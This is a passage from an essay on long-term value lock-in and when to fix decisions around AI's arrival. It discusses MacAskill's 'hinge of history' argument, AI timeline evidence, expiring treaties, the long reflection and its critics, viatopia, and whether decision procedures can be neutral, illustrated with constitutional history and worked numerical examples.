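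*AGI and Lock-in* gives a general argument that some opportunity must be the last. If society has a fixed chance each year of entering a state that it will never leave, it will eventually enter one. A chance of 0.1 percent a year adds up to 63 percent over a thousand years and 99 percent over five thousand. If the chance instead fell to almost nothing and stayed there, that would suggest that someone or something had already stabilised society to some extent. But the argument doesn't show that the last opportunity will come with AI or in this century.

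In 2020, Garfinkel told Lempel and colleagues that he wasn't confident that many open decisions about AI would lock in and stay important for a very long time. He could see why values written into software might be harder to change than traditional institutions. But if people hand over control gradually, or only after many decades, it is much less clear that early decisions will still matter at the end. A gradual handover would also give people many chances to correct mistakes.

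The commenter's bet is reasonable as a guide to effort. Suppose there is a 20 percent chance that AI is the last opportunity, in which case good work on the transition is worth 100 points. Otherwise the work is worth 10 points, because later generations can repair most failures. The less likely case then contributes 20 points to the work's expected value, and the more likely case contributes 8.

It is a much worse guide to locking things in. If AI is the last opportunity, nobody will be able to undo a bad choice. Someone who makes the bet should therefore take more care over the decision, as well as being more determined not to miss the opportunity.

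### Is this century unusually influential?

Philosophers have had a broader version of this argument about the present period as a whole. Derek Parfit wrote that we live during "the hinge of history", because our new powers could end humanity or let it spread through the galaxy. MacAskill tests the claim by defining how *influential* a time is as the amount of good someone can expect to do by spending a given amount of resources directly at that time, rather than investing them. On this definition, knowledge matters as much as opportunity. A hunter-gatherer who could have changed the course of history, but had no way of knowing it, lived at a pivotal time but not an influential one. In terms of the timing rule, the opportunity was about to close, but a choice made then would have been little better than a guess.

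MacAskill thought it very unlikely that we are among the most influential people who will ever live. If a trillion trillion people are still to come, and we were equally likely to be any of them, our chance of being among the million most influential would be one in a million trillion. Even if a much smaller future population made the chance one in a hundred million, raising it to one in ten would take evidence about ten million times more likely if the claim were true than if it were false. For comparison, the result of a well-run medical trial that just reaches statistical significance is about three times more likely if the treatment works than if it doesn't.

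He also made a version of the argument from 1700. An educated European in 1600, who believed that witches could summon storms, would have done more good by leaving money to us than by spending it on the causes of the day. Money left to successors can also grow, multiplying about 17,000 times in two centuries at 5 percent a year. The opportunity to shape the future does not grow in this way, so the point about growth applies poorly to lock-in, but the point about ignorance applies very well.

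However, MacAskill accepted that our time is unusual in two ways. Everyone still lives on one planet, where a single group can affect everybody, and the economy is growing at a rate that can't last. Growth of 2 percent a year for ten thousand years would produce 10¹⁹ times today's world output for every atom in the galaxy. If a few critical inventions decide the future, people are more likely to reach them while technology is advancing this fast. He thought these facts favoured the next few thousand years over everything after them, but did little to favour this century over the next. If the next few centuries offer similar opportunities, we can delay locking decisions in.

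Mogensen (2022), in *The hinge of history hypothesis*, identifies a mistake in the most natural way of setting the starting probability, which is to divide by the average size of the future. He explains that people who are unsure how large the future will be should instead work out their chance of being among the most influential for each possible size, then average those chances. If there is a 10 percent chance that the 7.7 billion people now alive are the last, the probability that we are among the million most influential people from now on is at least one in 77,000. That is still small, but it is more than ten trillion times larger than one in a million trillion. The increase comes from futures in which humanity soon dies out and so also loses the opportunity to choose.

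Mogensen also found it unclear what counts as investing. MacAskill counts time spent increasing the number of altruists as an investment, but seems to treat shaping the values of an age as direct spending. The distinction is just as hard to draw for a generation that leaves the future open and tries to raise wiser successors, because it postpones the choice while also influencing what will be chosen.

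MacAskill has since changed his mind about the importance of the present. He told 80,000 Hours that he had been informally comparing predictions based on broad historical trends with predictions based on an understanding of what drives a particular change, and that the second kind had done better on the coronavirus, solar power and AI. He added that the next five to ten years should bring unusually fast progress, because spending on AI is going from a tiny fraction of the economy to a large one, which can happen only once. He acknowledged that superforecasters, people with excellent records of prediction, don't share many of these views.

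His new view bears mainly on how soon the opportunity might close. It gives much less reason to think that people today would choose well. In the same interview he said that, as a moral philosopher, he had "no clue" what a good society of humans and trillions of AI beings would look like.

### How fast the opportunity may close

Progress in AI is the best available evidence on timing, though it is indirect. Wiblin reviewed it in July in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*. The evaluation group METR measures software tasks by how long they take a human professional, and tracks the longest tasks that the best models complete at least half the time. That length doubled every seven months until mid-2024 and every four months since, which is an eightfold increase each year. By July the best models had reached the limit of METR's tests and often completed tasks that would take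 a person 12 to 24 hours.

Wiblin's forecast for AGI moved about a year closer during 2026. He thought AI systems could plausibly take over all AI research by 2028. Paul Christiano, whose argument about patience came up earlier, wrote in March that transformative AI arriving within one to four years would fit existing trends. But Wiblin saw a real chance that the process would last until the mid-2030s. METR's tasks are well specified and easy to check, so skill at them may not carry over to messier work such as running a business. Even fully automated research might speed up progress only modestly if there were too few chips to run all the experiments.

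AGI might arrive without closing the opportunity to choose, so a forecast for AGI can't be used directly as the chance of losing that opportunity. Forethought reported in August 2025 that the forecasting site Metaculus gave a 77 percent chance of AGI by 2045. If AGI would close the opportunity half the time, the chance of losing it by then would be about 38 percent, but the one-half figure is a guess with little evidence for it. With a default worth 20, 38 percent is just under the 40 percent threshold, so a slightly higher guess would reverse the advice.

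The opportunity could also close before AGI arrives, if a group had already reached what Forethought calls lock-in escape velocity. But most people who tried to lock something in before AGI would have to rely on written rules, which seldom last, so a choice they made now might be worth much less than the 50 points in these examples.

People can also try to reduce the risk of losing the opportunity. If the present choice is worth 50, a later one 70 and the default 20, a 50 percent chance that the opportunity closes makes waiting worth 45, so locking in now is better. If an agreement to slow AI development cut that chance to 30 percent, waiting would be worth 55. Waiting would then be at least as good as locking in now, as long as the agreement's drawbacks came to no more than five points.

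Several groups have proposed something like this. Zvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* quotes an appeal in which 1,224 employees of leading AI companies ask the US government to support international work on the tools needed to pace automated AI development. They want the means to slow down later, not a slowdown now. The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, would go further and delay superintelligence until 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026).

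Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, propose a coalition led by the United States and China that would limit the scale of AI training and restrict dangerous research. Because the parties don't trust one another, the plan relies heavily on verification. In the example of the two factions, verification would let each side wait without having to trust the other to hold back.

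## Locking in procedures instead of outcomes

An agreement to slow AI development would restrain one technology and leave almost every other question to later generations. A generation could be just as selective on other issues. It could also lock in a procedure for making a decision without locking in the outcome.

### Testing one issue at a time

In the earlier model, squared losses on separate issues add up, so a generation can compare its own choice with the default on each issue. The figures below are invented.

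| Issue | Loss from fixing it now | Loss under the default | Gain from fixing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on slavery | 0.5 | 4 | 3.5 |
| Ban on duelling | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Division of distant stars | 6 | 9 | 3 |
| Population policy | 6 | 2 | −4 |

The ban on slavery passes easily and the population policy fails. Anyone who had to choose both or neither should choose neither, because fixing both loses 6.5 and fixing neither loses 6. Fixing only the ban loses 2.5.

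Being sure of the right answer isn't enough to justify lock-in. Few people doubt that duelling should stay illegal, but hardly anything pushes societies back towards it, so a permanent ban gains very little. If having to enforce a permanent rule subtracted one point from its value, a permanent ban on duelling wouldn't be worth having.

A strong threat isn't enough to justify lock-in either. Dividing the stars now is better than letting rivals grab them, but waiting may be better still. If later choosers would lose only 1 point, then under the timing rule, waiting is better as long as the chance of losing the opportunity is below 62.5 percent. Slavery is different because later people have little left to learn about it. If they could reduce the loss only from 0.5 to 0.4, waiting would make sense only if that chance was below 3 percent. The case for lock-in is therefore strongest when people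 are confident of the answer and competition threatens to overturn it, since they then gain little by waiting and risk a lot.

Population policy shows why people might fix a procedure instead of an outcome. Present people know too little to set the policy, but under the default, competition and drift would partly determine it. A rule could prevent fast-growing groups from deciding the policy through numbers alone and leave the decision to later people. If the rule removed three quarters of the default's loss and added 0.3 through its own bias, the total loss would be 0.8, lower than the loss from either setting the policy now or accepting the default.

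MacAskill similarly suggests that international norms could stop any country from becoming too populous, much as antitrust law stops one firm from dominating a market (quoted in Hanson's review, *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*). MacAskill calls the general problem the "lock-in paradox", because people may have to lock in some institutions to prevent a much more thorough lock-in of values.

The calculations assume that the issues are separate. But a power that could stop slavery everywhere could probably also impose a population policy, so enforcing one good rule makes it easier to add bad ones.

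### What constitutions have tried to fix

The framers of the American constitution protected the slave trade, but only for twenty years. Congress could not ban the import of enslaved people before 1808, and Article V barred amending that clause until then. Traders brought in tens of thousands of people in the meantime, many of them through Charleston after South Carolina reopened its trade in 1803. Congress passed a ban in 1807, and it took effect on 1 January 1808, the first day the constitution allowed.

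The framers had locked in a terrible outcome, and the expiry date limited the harm. In 1861, Congress approved an amendment with no expiry date. Its supporters hoped to avert civil war by forbidding any future amendment that would let Congress interfere with slavery in the states. A few states ratified it before the war made it irrelevant. If enough had ratified it, it would on its face have ruled out the Thirteenth Amendment, which abolished slavery in 1865.

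Article V also forbids taking away a state's equal vote in the Senate without its consent, and that rule never expires. In 1790 the most populous state, Virginia, had more than ten times as many people as Delaware. California now has nearly 70 times as many as Wyoming. The framers fixed a procedure, and migration has made the representation it produces increasingly unequal.

Germany's Basic Law of 1949 contains the best-known attempt to protect principles from any majority. Its drafters remembered that the Nazis had obtained a two-thirds vote for the Enabling Act of 1933, which let Hitler's government make laws without parliament. Two-thirds majorities in both legislative chambers can change most of the Basic Law, and they have done so more than sixty times. But Article 79(3) forbids amendments that affect certain principles, including human dignity, democracy and the rule of law. The Federal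 Constitutional Court can strike down an amendment that breaches them.

These principles do well on the issue-by-issue test. The drafters had just seen what a dictatorship does, so they had little doubt about the answer and good reason to fear a relapse. The drafters also left later judges a lot of room to decide what dignity requires, so the meaning of a clause may change even if nobody can amend it. In 1970 the court upheld an amendment that let the authorities tap people's phones without telling them or allowing them to go to court, although three judges thought it breached the unamendable principles. Under Article 146, the Basic Law itself will lapse if the German people freely adopt a new constitution.

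### May one generation bind another?

In a September 1789 letter to James Madison, included in *The Madison-Jefferson Exchange on the Ratification and the Bill of Rights*, Thomas Jefferson called it self-evident that the earth belongs "in usufruct to the living" and that the dead have no power over it. Usufruct is a right to use property without damaging it. He concluded that every law and constitution should expire after 19 years, because mortality tables showed that half the adults alive at any moment would be dead by about then.

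Jefferson didn't think it was enough for the living to be able to repeal old laws, because factions and corrupt representatives can block a repeal that most people want. A law with an expiry date ends unless somebody renews it.

Madison disagreed, arguing that the dead leave improvements as well as burdens, so the living may owe something in return. The Federalist Society's *The Earth Belongs to the Living* counts the constitution among those improvements. Madison also expected regular expiry to weaken respect for government and to cause violent struggles over property as each deadline approached. Finally, nobody born into a society has voted to accept majority rule. If going along with existing arrangements doesn't count as consent, Madison argued, even a living majority has no right to bind the minority.

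Jefferson's premise supports some kinds of lock-in. Someone with usufruct must hand the property on intact, so a generation may not use up what its successors would need to govern themselves. This counts against irreversible acts, such as letting one company claim the distant stars. The objection that the dead should not rule the living is also weaker when a rule protects some of the living from others. A permanent ban on slavery takes away a power that nobody should have, and it leaves more people able to govern themselves. Jefferson, who enslaved hundreds of people during his life, did not extend his principle to them.

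### Agreements that expire

Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025) revives Jefferson's idea by proposing that major new laws and institutions lapse after a set period, such as 20 years, unless people reauthorise them. If AI greatly speeds up events, the period could be measured in computation instead of years. Forethought recommends expiry dates mainly for decisions that people aren't yet wise enough to make well, such as what rights to give AIs.

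It cites Intelsat, the project that built the first global network of communications satellites, as a success. Countries set it up under interim agreements, began negotiating permanent ones after five years, and brought those into force four years later. The temporary terms helped persuade countries other than the United States to join.

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) includes a draft treaty on the same model. Nine founding countries, led by the United States, would control all training of the most powerful AI systems. The founders would have to replace the treaty within five years of developing AGI, or by 2045 if that came sooner. The United States would have 52 percent of the votes, enough to settle ordinary matters alone. Major decisions, including amendments, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of six of the nine founders,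 so the United States could block any amendment but couldn't pass one alone.

The members would enforce the treaty mainly by shutting countries out of all AI-related trade if they trained large models without permission. To guard against an American takeover, the leaders of every founding country would also have kill switches for the project's data centres.

An expiry date is useful only if somebody can make the institution obey it. Forethought itself thinks that whoever controls superintelligence might gradually become something like a world government. When the treaty expired, the weaker members might have to accept whatever terms the project offered.

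Choosing what should trigger expiry is also hard. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, considers it unclear under what conditions limits on AI should be relaxed. A ten-year limit might end before anyone knows how to build safe systems. A limit that lasts until experts declare the systems safe could continue as long as those experts wished.

Expiry suits uncertain questions much better than settled ones. A law that lapses every 19 years needs 52 renewals to last a thousand years. If each renewal had a 95 percent chance of success, a ban on slavery would have only a 7 percent chance of lasting that long.

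Keeping everything temporary can also prevent good bargains. Forethought's *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?* argues that people are most likely to agree on mutually beneficial terms while nobody knows who will come out ahead. For example, suppose two countries each have an even chance of winning 100 galaxies, and each values 50 galaxies at 70 points and 100 galaxies at 100 points. If they promise now to share equally, each is sure of 70 points instead of averaging 50. Once one country has won, it would lose 30 points by sharing, so it has no selfish reason to agree to a deal then, or to keep an earlier promise unless that promise is binding. Forethought would cap how much of their future resources people could stake, and would let them void deals that were clearly misconceived from the start.

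### The long reflection

The philosopher Toby Ord would postpone a much larger set of decisions. In *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity's potential futures* (Wiblin, Koehler and Harris, 2020), he says humanity should first make itself safe from extinction and other permanent catastrophes, then spend as long as it needs working out what sort of future would be best (the "long reflection"), and only then bring that future about.

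*Quotes about the long reflection* (MichaelA, 2020) collects estimates of how long the reflection should last. Ord guesses centuries or more, while MacAskill has suggested ten thousand years and even a million. If the future lasts a billion years, as it might, ten thousand years is the same fraction of it as about seven hours is of an 80-year life.

People would commit to avoiding irreversible steps until they were confident enough about them. Ord doesn't want ordinary life to stop, and he compares the period to the Renaissance. People also wouldn't have to settle every moral question first, as long as they were sure enough of the broad shape of their goal. MacAskill would have AI systems contribute arguments but leave the judgements to people, at least at first. He thinks it would be reckless to tell an AI to work out what is right and then do it.

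Ord would keep even this commitment open to change. He suggests requiring a large supermajority for the most dangerous steps instead of forbidding them. People could then still choose extinction in the unlikely event that they thought it best, but they would be much less likely to cause it by accident. If they still disagreed about values, he would settle for the best compromise they could reach.

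More time may not be what people need most. *The Long (Self-)Correction* objects that the long reflection seems to treat a lack of time to think as humanity's main problem. Ord admits that political debate today falls far below the standard he has in mind.

Nobody has explained in detail who would enforce the long reflection. MichaelA's partial answer is that a civilisation that had already made itself safe would probably have learned how to restrain reckless groups. But Felix Stocker's *Reflecting on the Long Reflection* argues that making civilisation safe first could mean settling questions the reflection is meant to examine. Ending the risk of nuclear war, for example, might take a world government. People might also alter human nature to prepare for the reflection before they had decided whether they should.

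Stocker also doubts that 500 generations would give up benefits for the sake of distant descendants. Any group that expected someone else to break the pause would have a reason to break it first. If there were a 1 percent chance each century that someone broke the pause, a three-century reflection would have a 97 percent chance of finishing, and a ten-thousand-year one 37 percent. Very fast computers might do the thinking in days, but Stocker points out that people could still make terrible mistakes while building them.

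### Hanson's objection

Hanson (2021), in *‘Long reflection’ is crazy bad idea*, argues that preventing irreversible change for centuries would require a world government. Many small choices, such as where people live and how they work, add up within a few decades to changes that would be extremely hard to undo. Preventing all such changes would take much more control than preventing nuclear war or pandemics.

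Hanson also fears that the reflection might never end. People who grew up in a static world would get used to it, and many would come to think it ideal. If ending the reflection required a strong consensus, a small group could keep it going forever. In his review of MacAskill's book, he adds that values would probably converge much faster under central powers that limited competition than under competition.

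Supporters can reply that the long reflection would have to prevent only changes that nobody could reverse even in principle, which would allow nearly everything Hanson mentions. But short of extinction, few changes are strictly irreversible, and the others differ only in how hard they would be to undo. Somebody would have to decide which changes were too hard to undo, and that would be a very powerful position.

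People can evidently live with little change, since most human societies changed slowly until a few centuries ago. But those societies had no means of changing quickly, so nobody had to hold them back. Others defend the long reflection as better than an AI takeover or the sort of competition Bostrom describes. They may well be right, but their defence is weaker if people could avoid those dangers with narrower rules.

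How easily the reflection could end depends on the voting rule. If ending it took a two-thirds majority, just over a third of voters could prolong it indefinitely. If it took a simple majority, 51 percent could commit everyone to something irreversible. The reflection could instead lapse each century unless a majority renewed it, which would remove the minority's veto. But rivals would then have reason to prepare for a race as each deadline approached, much as Madison feared.

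### Viatopia

MacAskill now prefers a broader idea, viatopia. Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026) defines it as an intermediate stage that puts society on course for a near-best future, even if nobody yet knows what that future would contain. "Near-best" means at least 90 percent as good as the best future available. The long reflection is one proposal for what viatopia could look like. MacAskill compares a society aiming for viatopia to lost travellers who climb to higher ground before choosing a route.

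His provisional list of what such a society needs includes things useful for almost any goal, such as wealth, scientific knowledge and a very low risk of catastrophe. The society should also keep many futures possible and conduct its debates so that better arguments win over time. These arrangements would have to be hard to overturn, so viatopia involves some lock-in too.

MacAskill hasn't settled who would enforce this, but he wants power to be widely distributed. In a 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, he praised the American Constitutional Convention for locking in a method that left room for experiment and debate, when it could have given one family absolute power. The comparison is only partly fair, because the convention also protected the slave trade.

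Wiblin asked MacAskill whether viatopia was a slightly vacuous idea. MacAskill replied that it was meant as a framework, but does lead to different advice. Someone with a fixed idea of utopia might hand control of the world to an AI that shared their favourite moral theory. Someone who preferred to solve urgent problems one at a time might hurry AI development to cure diseases. MacAskill would resist both if they risked locking in a very bad future. But it's hard to know whether a society is on track for a near-best future without some idea of what that future contains, so people who disagree about what it contains may also disagree about whether they have reached viatopia.

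### Banning agents that want only growth

A much narrower rule would ban what Carlsmith calls locusts, agents that want only to grow and consume resources. Almost everyone else, even a paperclip maker, has reason to support such a ban, so the uncertainty is low, and the threat is potentially severe. If locusts had a 20 percent chance of taking over without the ban, and a takeover would be a loss of 25, the default's expected loss would be 5. If the ban's loss from error were 0.5, it would be worthwhile as long as enforcing it added a loss of less than 4.5.

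Identifying locusts is the hard part, because the patient altruists whom Christiano and Shulman describe would also gather resources first and pursue their real aims much later. A ban on rapid expansion would therefore catch them too, and enforcing a ban on certain values would require inspectors to read minds reliably. It may be easier to regulate conduct, for example by limiting how much of a star system settlers may burn to launch more ships. Some locusts would still exist, but they would lose their main advantage.

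Enforcement would have to start before anyone left, because ships that get far enough ahead may be impossible to catch. Forethought suggests that new space laws could allow travel beyond the solar system only with international agreement, or only for verified scientific purposes. These restrictions could be temporary, or could start only when the space economy reached 1 percent of the size of Earth's. Countries could relax such launch rules through a later agreement more easily than they could relax rules built into ships already on their way to other galaxies.

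### Can a procedure be neutral?

Every procedure favours some outcomes. The Homebodies and Expanders from the earlier example could both get most of what they wanted by trading, while a majority vote could leave the Expanders with nothing, even though neither group's values had changed.

Who gets to vote matters just as much. If a million digital minds had the vote and doubled in number every month, they would outnumber eight billion humans in just over a year. Denying copies the vote would prevent this, but it might exclude most of the beings the decision would affect.

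Even asking people to reflect isn't neutral. MacAskill observes that some religious believers would refuse to risk their faith by considering other views, so a procedure that gave more weight to open-minded reflection would put them at a disadvantage. Waiting also favors people who care about the distant future over those who are ill now and might have been saved by faster progress.

Lukas Gloor, whom MichaelA quotes, has a related objection on behalf of people who care most about preventing suffering. He points out that careful and compassionate people would avoid most terrible futures anyway. The greater danger is that such people never gain control, and keeping options open does little to prevent that. Keeping options open does seem fair to those who care most about suffering, because humanity could still decide not to settle space if careful reflection proved them right. But someone who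 shares Gloor's concern may want firm protections against extreme suffering before the reflection begins, which others might see as prejudging its result.

Stocker doubts that some values can be reconciled. No city could fully combine the broad political freedom Athens gave its citizens with the military discipline Sparta demanded. A procedure could let different communities pursue each ideal, but only if they agreed to leave one another alone, and that agreement would already favour the Athenian view of freedom.

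Even if a procedure isn't neutral, people can ask how large its bias is. The population rule described earlier had a total loss of 0.8, of which 0.3 came from bias. If the loss from bias were four times as large, the total would be 1.7, still below the default's loss of 2. Groups have good reason to exaggerate a rule's bias if they expect to lose under it and to deny the bias if they expect to win. People are more likely to judge a rule fairly before they know which group they will be in, so the rules for dividing the stars may be easier to agree on now than when someone is ready to launch.
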